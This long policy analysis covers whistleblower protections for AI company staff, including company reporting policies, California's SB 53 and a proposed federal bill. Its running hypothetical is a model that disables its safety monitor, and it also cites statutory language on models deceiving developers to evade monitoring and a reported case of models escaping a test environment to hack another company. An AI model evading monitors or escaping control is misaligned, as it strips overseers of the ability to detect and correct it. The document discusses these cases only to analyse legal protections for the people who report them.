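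Employees can also raise mistaken alarms. A researcher may see a worrying test result without knowing that another team has already fixed the problem. If she goes to the press, the company may suffer for a danger that no longer exists, and people may pay less attention to the next warning. An internal review would catch many such mistakes, which is a good reason for the signers' condition, but it can do so only if employees are willing to use it.

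Public warnings might also damage trust inside the company and weaken the candour that safety teams depend on. The signers' condition helps with this too, because it makes public release a last resort. But a colleague who writes a frank memo still can't know whether it will become public in a later dispute.

Some employees, however, already distrust the internal channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one respondent to an anonymous survey who expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. One former insider believed that managers automatically learned who had attended training on the procedures. These are only a few comments, and AIWI campaigns for stronger protections, but a company would find such fears hard to detect.

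AIWI also cites research from George Washington University on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. This suggests that a company shouldn't treat frequent reports as a sign of disloyalty, though it doesn't prove that reporting prevents fines or lawsuits, because well-run companies may attract more reports.

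### The campaign for publication

Employees and outsiders can't judge a reporting channel without knowing its rules. In July 2025 AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign, which more than 35 signatories have joined. At the time, OpenAI was the only frontier AI developer that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI (2025). The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

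AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, because the policies describe procedures and contain no designs or code. Companies in other industries, such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, already publish theirs. AIWI also cites a 2024 survey of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which also published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AI developers might reply that a public policy invites lawsuits whenever they depart from it, though that would be an advantage for employees.

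Good company rules matter because most whistleblowers report internally first. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received SEC awards in 2021 had done so, as had those in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The 95% figure doesn't show how often internal reports lead to retaliation, and one would expect it to be high because employers find it hard to punish someone whose report they don't know about. Even so, the National Whistleblower Center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially if the company's lawyers handle the reports.

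### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI set up its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, two months before the letter. OpenAI (2024) published its first Raising Concerns Policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy for running the reporting channels through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any claim. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page version.

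In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table compares the text of OpenAI's policy with AIWI's description of Anthropic's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services; former staff only where EU law requires it | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
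| What can they report? | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; other misconduct falls under unpublished policies |
| Who receives reports? | Managers, Compliance, human resources, Legal or the Integrity Line; also any public authority | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
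| How does it protect anonymity? | OpenAI says it cannot access the data that would identify an Integrity Line user | Staff can report anonymously through a tool from the compliance firm NAVEX |
| What does it promise about retaliation? | A ban, with dismissal as a possible penalty for offenders | Internal reports of breaches count as legally protected |
| Does it allow public statements? | It gives no permission, but notes that EU law protects some | A separate promise covers public safety concerns, but not the release of secrets |

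OpenAI's policy fits the monitor case well because the researcher doesn't need to suspect a violation of law. Its examples of safety concerns include new model capabilities and weaknesses in monitoring. She is also "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI recommends the California Attorney General's hotline for reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues" as well as violations. OpenAI has therefore promised not to punish her for some reports that section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would not protect.

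However, OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some cases, including retaliation, it may also check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. AIWI welcomes these deadlines in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), but the policy sets them out only for misconduct. OpenAI tells an employee who raises a safety concern when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for this.

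The review is also narrow, because the Compliance team and its experts consider only whether "the right decision makers" had enough information to make the decision. If the relevant executives knew that the model could disable its monitor and approved the release anyway, Compliance could close the matter without deciding whether they were right. It can also take the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found no way for the employee to appeal or go directly to that committee, so in practice OpenAI decides whether its own process has failed.

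The policy does not permit public warnings that use confidential information. It lists media leaks as an example of misconduct, so employees are asked to report a colleague who calls a journalist. It also doesn't mention independent evaluators as recipients of concerns, so it falls short of the letter's second principle. By the signers' standard, OpenAI's staff should still be free to take their concerns to the public.

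OpenAI tells employees in the EU, in an appendix, that the law may protect public disclosure if the company or an authority failed to act in time, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. These conditions come close to defining when a process has failed, but OpenAI does not give staff in California the same explanation.

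OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata" that would reveal who used the Integrity Line, but the policy doesn't give employees a means of checking this. Even without metadata, the content of a report may identify its author. If only three people ran the test on the monitor, a manager who reads a detailed account of it can guess who wrote it.

The definition of retaliation is broad and includes isolating someone because she raised a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employer needs this exclusion to manage staff who have reported something, but a manager who wanted to punish the researcher could describe the punishment in the same terms. AIWI adds that internal policies don't create enforceable rights unless they explicitly do so, and that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. The researcher may therefore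 be unable to enforce OpenAI's promise in court.

Anthropic's reporting policy would help an employee who thinks a model is dangerous to release only if the release might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic removed one of the scaling policy's main commitments in February 2026, so she may no longer be able to report some releases as breaches. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also lists a general forum for safety suggestions and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, but it describes the anonymous channel as specifically for breaches of the scaling policy. She might therefore have to give her name to warn about a danger that the scaling policy doesn't cover.

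Reports at Anthropic also go to a company officer, so the channel doesn't by itself provide the independent recipient the signers wanted. AIWI was unsure what legal basis Anthropic had for describing internal reports as protected. It praised the company for promising to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, a promise no other frontier AI developer had made publicly.

According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each disclosed that it had a whistleblowing policy but had not published it by late January 2026. Outsiders therefore can't check whom the policies cover, what staff may report and to whom, how the companies protect anonymity, what they promise about retaliation, or whether they allow public statements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of the companies, xAI confirmed that its policy was not public.

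There is a little indirect evidence about two of them. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three, though this may not describe the rules at its AI laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) called Meta's scores for policy quality "reasonable" but said Meta undermined the policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A Meta employee would be wise to give that conduct more weight than the policy.

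### How outside groups rate the policies

AIWI rates six companies on how much they reveal about their whistleblowing systems. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including its scope, reporting channels and investigation procedures. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of results, such as the number of reports, retaliation complaints and whistleblower satisfaction. OpenAI reached Level 1 in 2024, and AIWI raised Anthropic's rating after the company's partial publication in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral remained at Level 0. None of the six had reached Level 2.

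As AIWI warns, a Level 1 rating shows little about a policy's quality. AIWI's examples of what a company should publish at that level include an appeal process and a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights. AIWI found neither in OpenAI's policy.

AIWI has separately reviewed the content of OpenAI's policy against standards that include Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It made 13 recommendations on the 2024 version, and in a preliminary assessment of the new version it found that OpenAI had at least partly followed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It still wanted the Compliance team to be clearly independent of executives and lawyers. It also noted that the policy omits some duties that SB 53 imposes, such as monthly updates to the person who reported, though OpenAI may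 carry them out anyway.

AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI developer's and thinks companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger ones. This is a reasonable guess if companies with good policies are more willing to publish them, but OpenAI published its policy after a scandal, which suggests outside pressure matters too.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies in an index that includes three whistleblowing indicators. These cover how transparent a company's policy is, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. A panel of seven experts combines them with an indicator on company structure into one grade for governance and accountability. In July 2026, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F, based on evidence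 gathered up to 3 June.

These grades are consistent with AIWI's preference for OpenAI's policy, because a company with a narrower policy can still score well on its structure or its record. In late 2025 the institute had noted no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since its previous edition. That counts in the company's favour, although a company whose staff were too frightened to complain could have the same record.

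The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) scored policies on whether they protected responsible disclosure to the media when internal and regulatory channels had failed or the public faced an imminent danger. This criterion closely matches the letter's fourth principle. Seven of the eight scores were zero, and the other was 3. On whether policies stated that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements could not block safety reports, four of the eight scores were 7 or higher. The November edition gave three companies a 10 and five a zero on protection for reports about broken safety commitments. Both sets of scores predate the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish, but neither company has since given its American staff a general right to take confidential warnings to the press.

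## California's SB 53

California has put into law some of the protections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reporting policies, which the companies can rewrite. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA* (2026). Most of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns documents that AI companies must publish or send to the state. Unlike section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, the bill's whistleblower rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 protect some employees who report a danger even if it breaks no law.

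### Which companies and which employees

The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. More companies have probably crossed the thresholds since. Anthropic expected the law to cover it, judging by a letter of support reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

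Once a company is a frontier developer, the whistleblower rules also cover dangers from its smaller models, so it can't answer a complaint by saying that the dangerous model took little compute to train.

The rules protect a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
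- A catastrophic risk, which the Act defines separately, turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The list of incidents only identifies whose job is covered, so none of them needs to have happened for an employee to report a concern. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected that a concern shouldn't have to end in such a dramatic event to be worth reporting. This objection confuses the rule on who may report with the rule on what they may report.

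SB 53's rule on who may report is vague. LawAI thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. It might also cover anyone in information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. But a court could limit it to the few members of a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 worked on safety teams, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so they have a good argument that they were covered.

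The law's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, including many of the people companies hire to attack their models in search of weaknesses. LawAI suggests that someone who has worked full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. The definition of who is protected also doesn't mention former employees, though the worst of OpenAI's contract terms applied to departing employees.

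Companies must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by giving each of them a written notice every year that the employee acknowledges. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says companies must notify all employees, but the statute requires notice only to covered ones. An annual notice could be useful evidence, because a company that had sent one to an employee would find it awkward to argue later that she wasn't covered. A company can avoid deciding who is covered by posting a workplace notice instead.

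### What she must have reason to believe

To be protected as a whistleblower, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The belief does not have to be correct.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

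- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

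SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk depends on how severe the incident could be, and requires only that the chance of it be "material". A model with a 1% chance of escaping control and injuring 2,000 people could therefore qualify, while one that is certain to escape and injure 40 could not, even though the second would injure twice as many people on average. An employee considering whether to report the first model would still have to guess whether a court would consider 1% material. LawAI worries that such guesswork will deter people from reporting. It also calls the threshold of more than 50 people unprecedented, because New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person.

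The other conditions exclude some large dangers. LawAI points out that a model might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and in different ways without causing a "single incident". A cyberattack directed by a person doesn't qualify either, whatever its scale. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the OnLabor blog, gives the example of an employee who discovers that a chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes among its users. That would be a serious danger to public health but probably not a catastrophic risk.

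Reporting a violation of SB 53 may be easier, since the law sets specific duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

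Section 1102.5 already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, so each of these duties creates another violation that employees are protected for reporting. LawAI considers this the Act's major success. The Act also reduces companies' incentive to avoid public promises about safety, because a large developer must now publish a framework. But each developer writes its own framework, and a vague one would be hard to breach.

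### Who may hear it, and whether the press may

A covered employee may make either kind of report to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can report to the Attorney General without telling the company first.

"Federal authority" is undefined, and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their own incident reports there. An employee could still report a violation to that office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency, but neither that section nor SB 53 would protect her if she told the office about a danger that broke no law.

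LawAI is a little too harsh in criticising the Act for not requiring the Attorney General to keep reports confidential, because the Act lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Older law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. After that review, the Attorney General may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Members of the public can't obtain the report through a public records request.

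The Act does not protect disclosure to the press or the public, because neither is on its list of recipients. Luskin nonetheless describes it as protecting employees who "warn the public about the dangers the technology may pose". LawAI, by contrast, finds no explicit protection for public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

The same list limits the ban on restrictive contracts, which covers only contracts that prevent disclosures to the listed recipients. Gantt writes that companies can't defeat the law's protections with broad non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, and he is right about reports to those recipients. The Act doesn't change the validity of clauses that stop employees from speaking publicly, such as to newspapers.

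This list has no general phrase that courts could stretch to include a newspaper. An employee who had gone public could argue that courts must construe the Act liberally and that its opening findings praise "public-facing information sharing", but courts use liberal construction to settle doubts about words in a statute. The legislature also exempted employees' reports from public records requests because their contents might endanger public safety, so it probably didn't mean to let employees publish the same contents. While the bill was pending, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* called for protecting people who go public when a company mishandles a report, when the danger is urgent, or when evidence might disappear, but the final text doesn't include that protection.

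### What contracts and policies may not do

A frontier developer may not adopt, sign or enforce any rule, policy or contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. The April 2025 version of the bill did not mention contracts. Adding them removed the doubt, noted earlier, about NDAs written for one person. The bill's sponsors had told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that companies' broad agreements could in practice stop employees from reporting safety concerns to the government. Because the ban covers enforcement, it should also apply to agreements that employees signed before 2026.

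It is less clear whether the ban covers contracts that discourage reports without preventing them. The SEC's rule covers such contracts because it prohibits actions that "impede" a report, but SB 53 forbids only contracts that "prevent" one. An employee who has waived a whistleblower award, or who can't understand a contract's carve-out for reporting, is still free to contact the Attorney General. A court might read "prevent" broadly, but companies have a better argument under SB 53 than under the SEC's rule.

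Unlike section 1102.5, the Act has no exclusion for employees who reveal trade secrets, so a covered employee can probably give the Attorney General technical proof without losing her protection against dismissal. But if she reports only a danger that breaks no law, the federal immunity for trade secret disclosures won't apply, because it requires a suspected violation of law. The company could still sue her under federal trade secret law, and she would have to argue that the suit was itself retaliation.

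The Act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a researcher on a secret defence project could have fewer rights than colleagues on other projects.

### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report dangers or violations anonymously. Every month, the developer must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

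These intervals are long compared with a release schedule. If an employee reports on 5 January that a model due out on 20 January is dangerous, the company could release it more than two weeks before her first update is due. The directors might not hear of her report until the end of March. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and doesn't require the company to delay the release while it investigates.

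An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous reporting channel, but she needs reasonable cause to sue for retaliation. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel as the legislature intended, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under the Act if the company punishes her. The Act doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify her, which will be easier if they let only a small group of covered employees use the channel. It also doesn't define what makes the reporting process "reasonable", so a company could have its own lawyers run it.

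The bill's sponsors said in April 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes. For those companies, the most significant change is probably the duty to tell the directors.

### Proving retaliation

The rules on proof favour the employee. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report, for legitimate and independent reasons.

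This helps with the risk that an employer will dismiss a whistleblower for copying a file. If the company had known about the copying for months and dismissed her a week after she called the Attorney General, she could use the timing to show that her report was a factor. The company would then need strong evidence, such as a record of dismissing others who copied similar files but reported nothing.

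A whistleblower can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, for example to stop a dismissal. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. For someone whose visa or unvested equity depends on her job, this could be worth more than damages several years later. The company may still discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

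If an employee wins a lawsuit under the Act, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers' fees. Luskin criticises the Act for not listing compensatory or punitive damages, and for setting no deadline for lawsuits, which she expects to cause further litigation. LawAI thinks an employee who wins could still recover damages, and the Act preserves remedies under other laws.

LawAI points out that the Act leaves the state's $10,000 penalty for retaliation unchanged, although a large developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 in less than eleven minutes. LawAI also notes that the Act doesn't protect family members, although many couples in the San Francisco area both work in AI.

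### The researcher and the monitor under SB 53

If the researcher who found that a model can disable its monitor works on a safety team, she is almost certainly a covered employee. Such a model might well evade its developer's control, but to report the danger, she also needs reason to think that this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, in one incident. She can describe an incident like that fairly easily if customers will let the model operate a power grid, but she will struggle if it will mostly summarise meetings, even though the flaw is the same.

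An employee may also find a violation of SB 53 even though no law forbids releasing a model without a working monitor. If a large developer's framework promises that every released model will have one, doing so would break that promise and violate the Act. If the model had disabled its monitor by deceiving staff during ordinary work, that might be a critical safety incident that the company had to report.

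Suppose instead that she works on product, adapting the model for customers, and reads about the monitor in a colleague's message. She has the same evidence, but managing the risk isn't her job.

| Recipient | Safety researcher reports a catastrophic danger | Product researcher reports the same danger | Either reports a violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
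| The Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected | Not protected | Protected, though trade secrets may be a problem for the product researcher |
| The Office of Emergency Services | Not protected | Not protected | Protected by section 1102.5, though trade secrets may be a problem for both |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

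The product researcher's best option may be to look for a violation. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees who aren't covered to report breaches of the Act under section 1102.5. But she may not know what the safety team promised or which incidents the company has reported. She could pass the evidence to a colleague on that team, who could report it with protection. Most companies would presumably welcome this, but if hers punished her for sharing the evidence, neither section would help unless she had reason to suspect a violation.

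### Why the legislature kept it narrow

The bill originally protected more people. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2025 covered any employee of a qualifying developer. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described protections for contractors as well. By September, the bill no longer covered contractors and protected only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The changes were large enough that the committee had to hear the bill again, according to the CalMatters (2025) transcript. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had also weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

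The April version's definition of danger required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of 50, but it covered cyberattacks whether or not a person directed them.

The Assembly committee said the amendments as a whole addressed opponents' concerns, but it gave no separate reason for limiting which employees could report a danger. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a much broader AI safety bill, the year before, so SB 53's supporters had good reason to compromise.

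The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed special whistleblower rules for AI. They argued that existing law tied protection to illegal acts, so everybody knew what an employee could report, whereas researchers may disagree sharply about what counts as a risk. They called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" subjective. They also thought older laws were enough, citing the protection for reports of unsafe working conditions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither would help in the monitor case, which doesn't involve working conditions or securities.

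Their concern about clarity is more serious, but it justifies defining the danger carefully rather than limiting who may report it. A safety researcher and a product researcher have to apply the same definition to the same test result. Limiting which employees are covered makes the law less clear, since many people can't tell whether they qualify.

LawAI offers a better defence, arguing that people who manage these risks can judge them best and will make better-informed reports. A product researcher is more likely to misread a test, or not to know that someone has fixed the problem. But a mistaken report to the Attorney General harms the company much less than a mistaken newspaper story, and the reasonable-cause requirement would already exclude the wildest claims. Excluding contractors is harder to defend on this ground, because an outside tester may understand the danger better than any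 employee.

### The first year

By mid-November 2026, no whistleblower report or retaliation suit under the Act appears to have become public. Employees' reports are confidential, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how many people have used the Act. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports his office has reviewed.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known allegation that a company had broken the Act. In September 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without publishing risk assessments that the company had promised, including on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Outsiders can notice that a document is missing, but they usually need an insider to show that a published one is false.

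OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 in August, including a duty to monitor models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. None of the proposals Engadget described would change the whistleblower rules.

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) described claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. LawAI had worried that a protected report might achieve nothing if the danger broke no specific law, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act in such cases. The lawsuit shows that he is willing to use broader laws, though a court has yet to decide whether they apply.

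Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. The office also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. SB 53 would give considerable protection to a covered OpenAI employee who did so, but none to a contractor who had tested the same models.

### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says SB 53 has inspired similar frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois, but this doesn't mean they copied its whistleblower rules. The Assembly committee's September 2025 comparison described New York's RAISE bill as protecting both employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. The governor had not yet acted on the bill, so this description may not match the final law. Illinois' SB 315 generally resembles SB 53, but that doesn't show that it includes whistleblower terms.

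Employees in Illinois and New York may need such terms less than Californians do. Both states' general whistleblower laws already cover some dangers to the public that involve no violation of law, and neither sets a threshold of 50 casualties. So the product researcher with the monitor might be better protected in Chicago or New York City than in San Francisco.

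## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law would make an AI employee's protection depend less on which state she works in. Senator Chuck Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the main proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), on 15 May 2025. House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, the same day. Congress has often written whistleblower laws for particular sectors, as it did for nuclear energy in 1978, according to CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

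The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Senate had referred it to its labour committee, and a year later the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the last action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). In late September Grassley tried to speed up the original bill through unanimous consent, which requires that no senator object. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

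### Who could report what, and to whom

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business engaged in commerce. The employer would not have to develop AI, so the bill would cover a technician at a private hospital who reports a dangerous AI diagnostic system. The definition of artificial intelligence is also broad, though it excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors.

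An employee could report any of these:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

An employee would need only a reasonable belief that she had found one of the problems the bill covers. These include security lapses that could allow AI technology to be stolen. An engineer who noticed that her company kept its newest model's weights on a poorly protected server could therefore report it before any theft, without naming a law that the company had broken.

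The bill would protect a whistleblower who reports to a manager or to anyone else at the company whom the whistleblower reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. It would also protect reports to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, but not to journalists or outside evaluators.

The bill doesn't create an office to receive reports. LawAI recommends that any federal law on AI whistleblowing set up a hotline or designated office with experience in handling sensitive information, and suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as one candidate. Without such an office, an employee would have to work out which agency could understand a warning about a frontier model and keep it secure.

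### Complaints, remedies and contracts

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. An employee who had not delayed the process in bad faith could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case if the secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. The option to sue matters because federal investigators can take much longer than that. They spent nearly four years on the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's complaint.

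The bill borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation whistleblower law, which gives employees 90 days to file a complaint, as Wilson and colleagues note. Employees could not sue without filing a complaint first, so an employee who spent four months looking for work before she saw a lawyer could lose her claim.

The time limits for going to court are longer but badly drafted. The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee learned the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a think tank, reads this as letting the employee sue until the later of the six-year and three-year deadlines. The bill doesn't say so, but the ten-year limit would have no effect if every claim expired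 after six years.

In a Labor Department complaint, the employee would have to show only that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The burden of proof would then shift to the company. Motives are hard to prove in these cases. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

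An employee who won would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The amount depends on whether back pay includes equity. Suppose a company dismissed an engineer earning $557,000 a year, the median for Anthropic engineers given earlier, and she won after a year without work. Double back pay would be between $480,000 and $620,000 if the court counted only her cash pay, or about $1.1 million if it also counted her equity.

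The bill doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think it probably lets an employee recover vested equity that she lost through retaliation, but they note that one court recently held that stock options are not wages. They propose adding equity explicitly to the definition of back pay. The bill does forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might help a former employee if a company excluded her from share sales after she reported it.

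No contract could waive or alter these rights. An employee who had signed a general release like OpenAI's could still sue over an earlier demotion for whistleblowing, and her employer could not make her go to arbitration before she sought relief. However, the bill would not stop companies from asking employees to sign such terms, or require them to tell staff that the terms have no effect. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in March 2026 that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when unenforceable.

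Gitau and colleagues would therefore add a ban modelled on the SEC's rule against impeding reports. It would cover any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict a protected report. A company could then no longer rely on a vague carve-out that only its lawyers understood.

### "Substantial and specific" danger

The Right to Warn signers complained that ordinary whistleblower law covers only illegal conduct. The bill would address much of that complaint by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger". The phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, and Illinois uses it for all employees. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Unlike SB 53, the bill would not require an employee reporting a danger to predict more than 50 casualties.

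"Substantial" refers to how serious the harm could be, while "specific" excludes worries that the employee can't tie to anything in particular. A court would probably ask how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and what would cause it. The bill covers dangers that AI "may pose", so the harm need not have begun.

Suppose a tester finds that a model disables its monitor in 30 of 200 runs. The company plans to release the model in three weeks to customers who will let it control industrial machinery. She can name the model, the failure, how often it happens and who might get hurt, so her warning should qualify easily. The same result in a model that writes advertising copy would be just as specific, but she would find it harder to show a substantial danger.

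Suppose a colleague forecasts that models built within two years may be uncontrollable. The harm he fears is enormous, but his warning isn't about any particular system, and the company could reply that it has nothing to respond to yet. A court would probably find his warning too general. He would have a better case if three successive models had evaded the monitor in 2%, 9% and 31% of tests, and the company had scheduled a larger one for March with the same monitor. His warning would then be about a specific planned model and based on a measured trend, and the company could still change its plan.

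A third employee believes only that the company moves too fast. She may be right, but she hasn't identified a danger. The reasonable-belief standard doesn't protect her, because it covers mistakes about facts and her belief is a judgement about strategy. If she knew that managers had cut a four-week test of whether a model helps with biological weapons to three days so they could meet a launch date, she could report that instead. Excluding beliefs like hers seems right, since almost any disagreement about company strategy would otherwise become a protected report.

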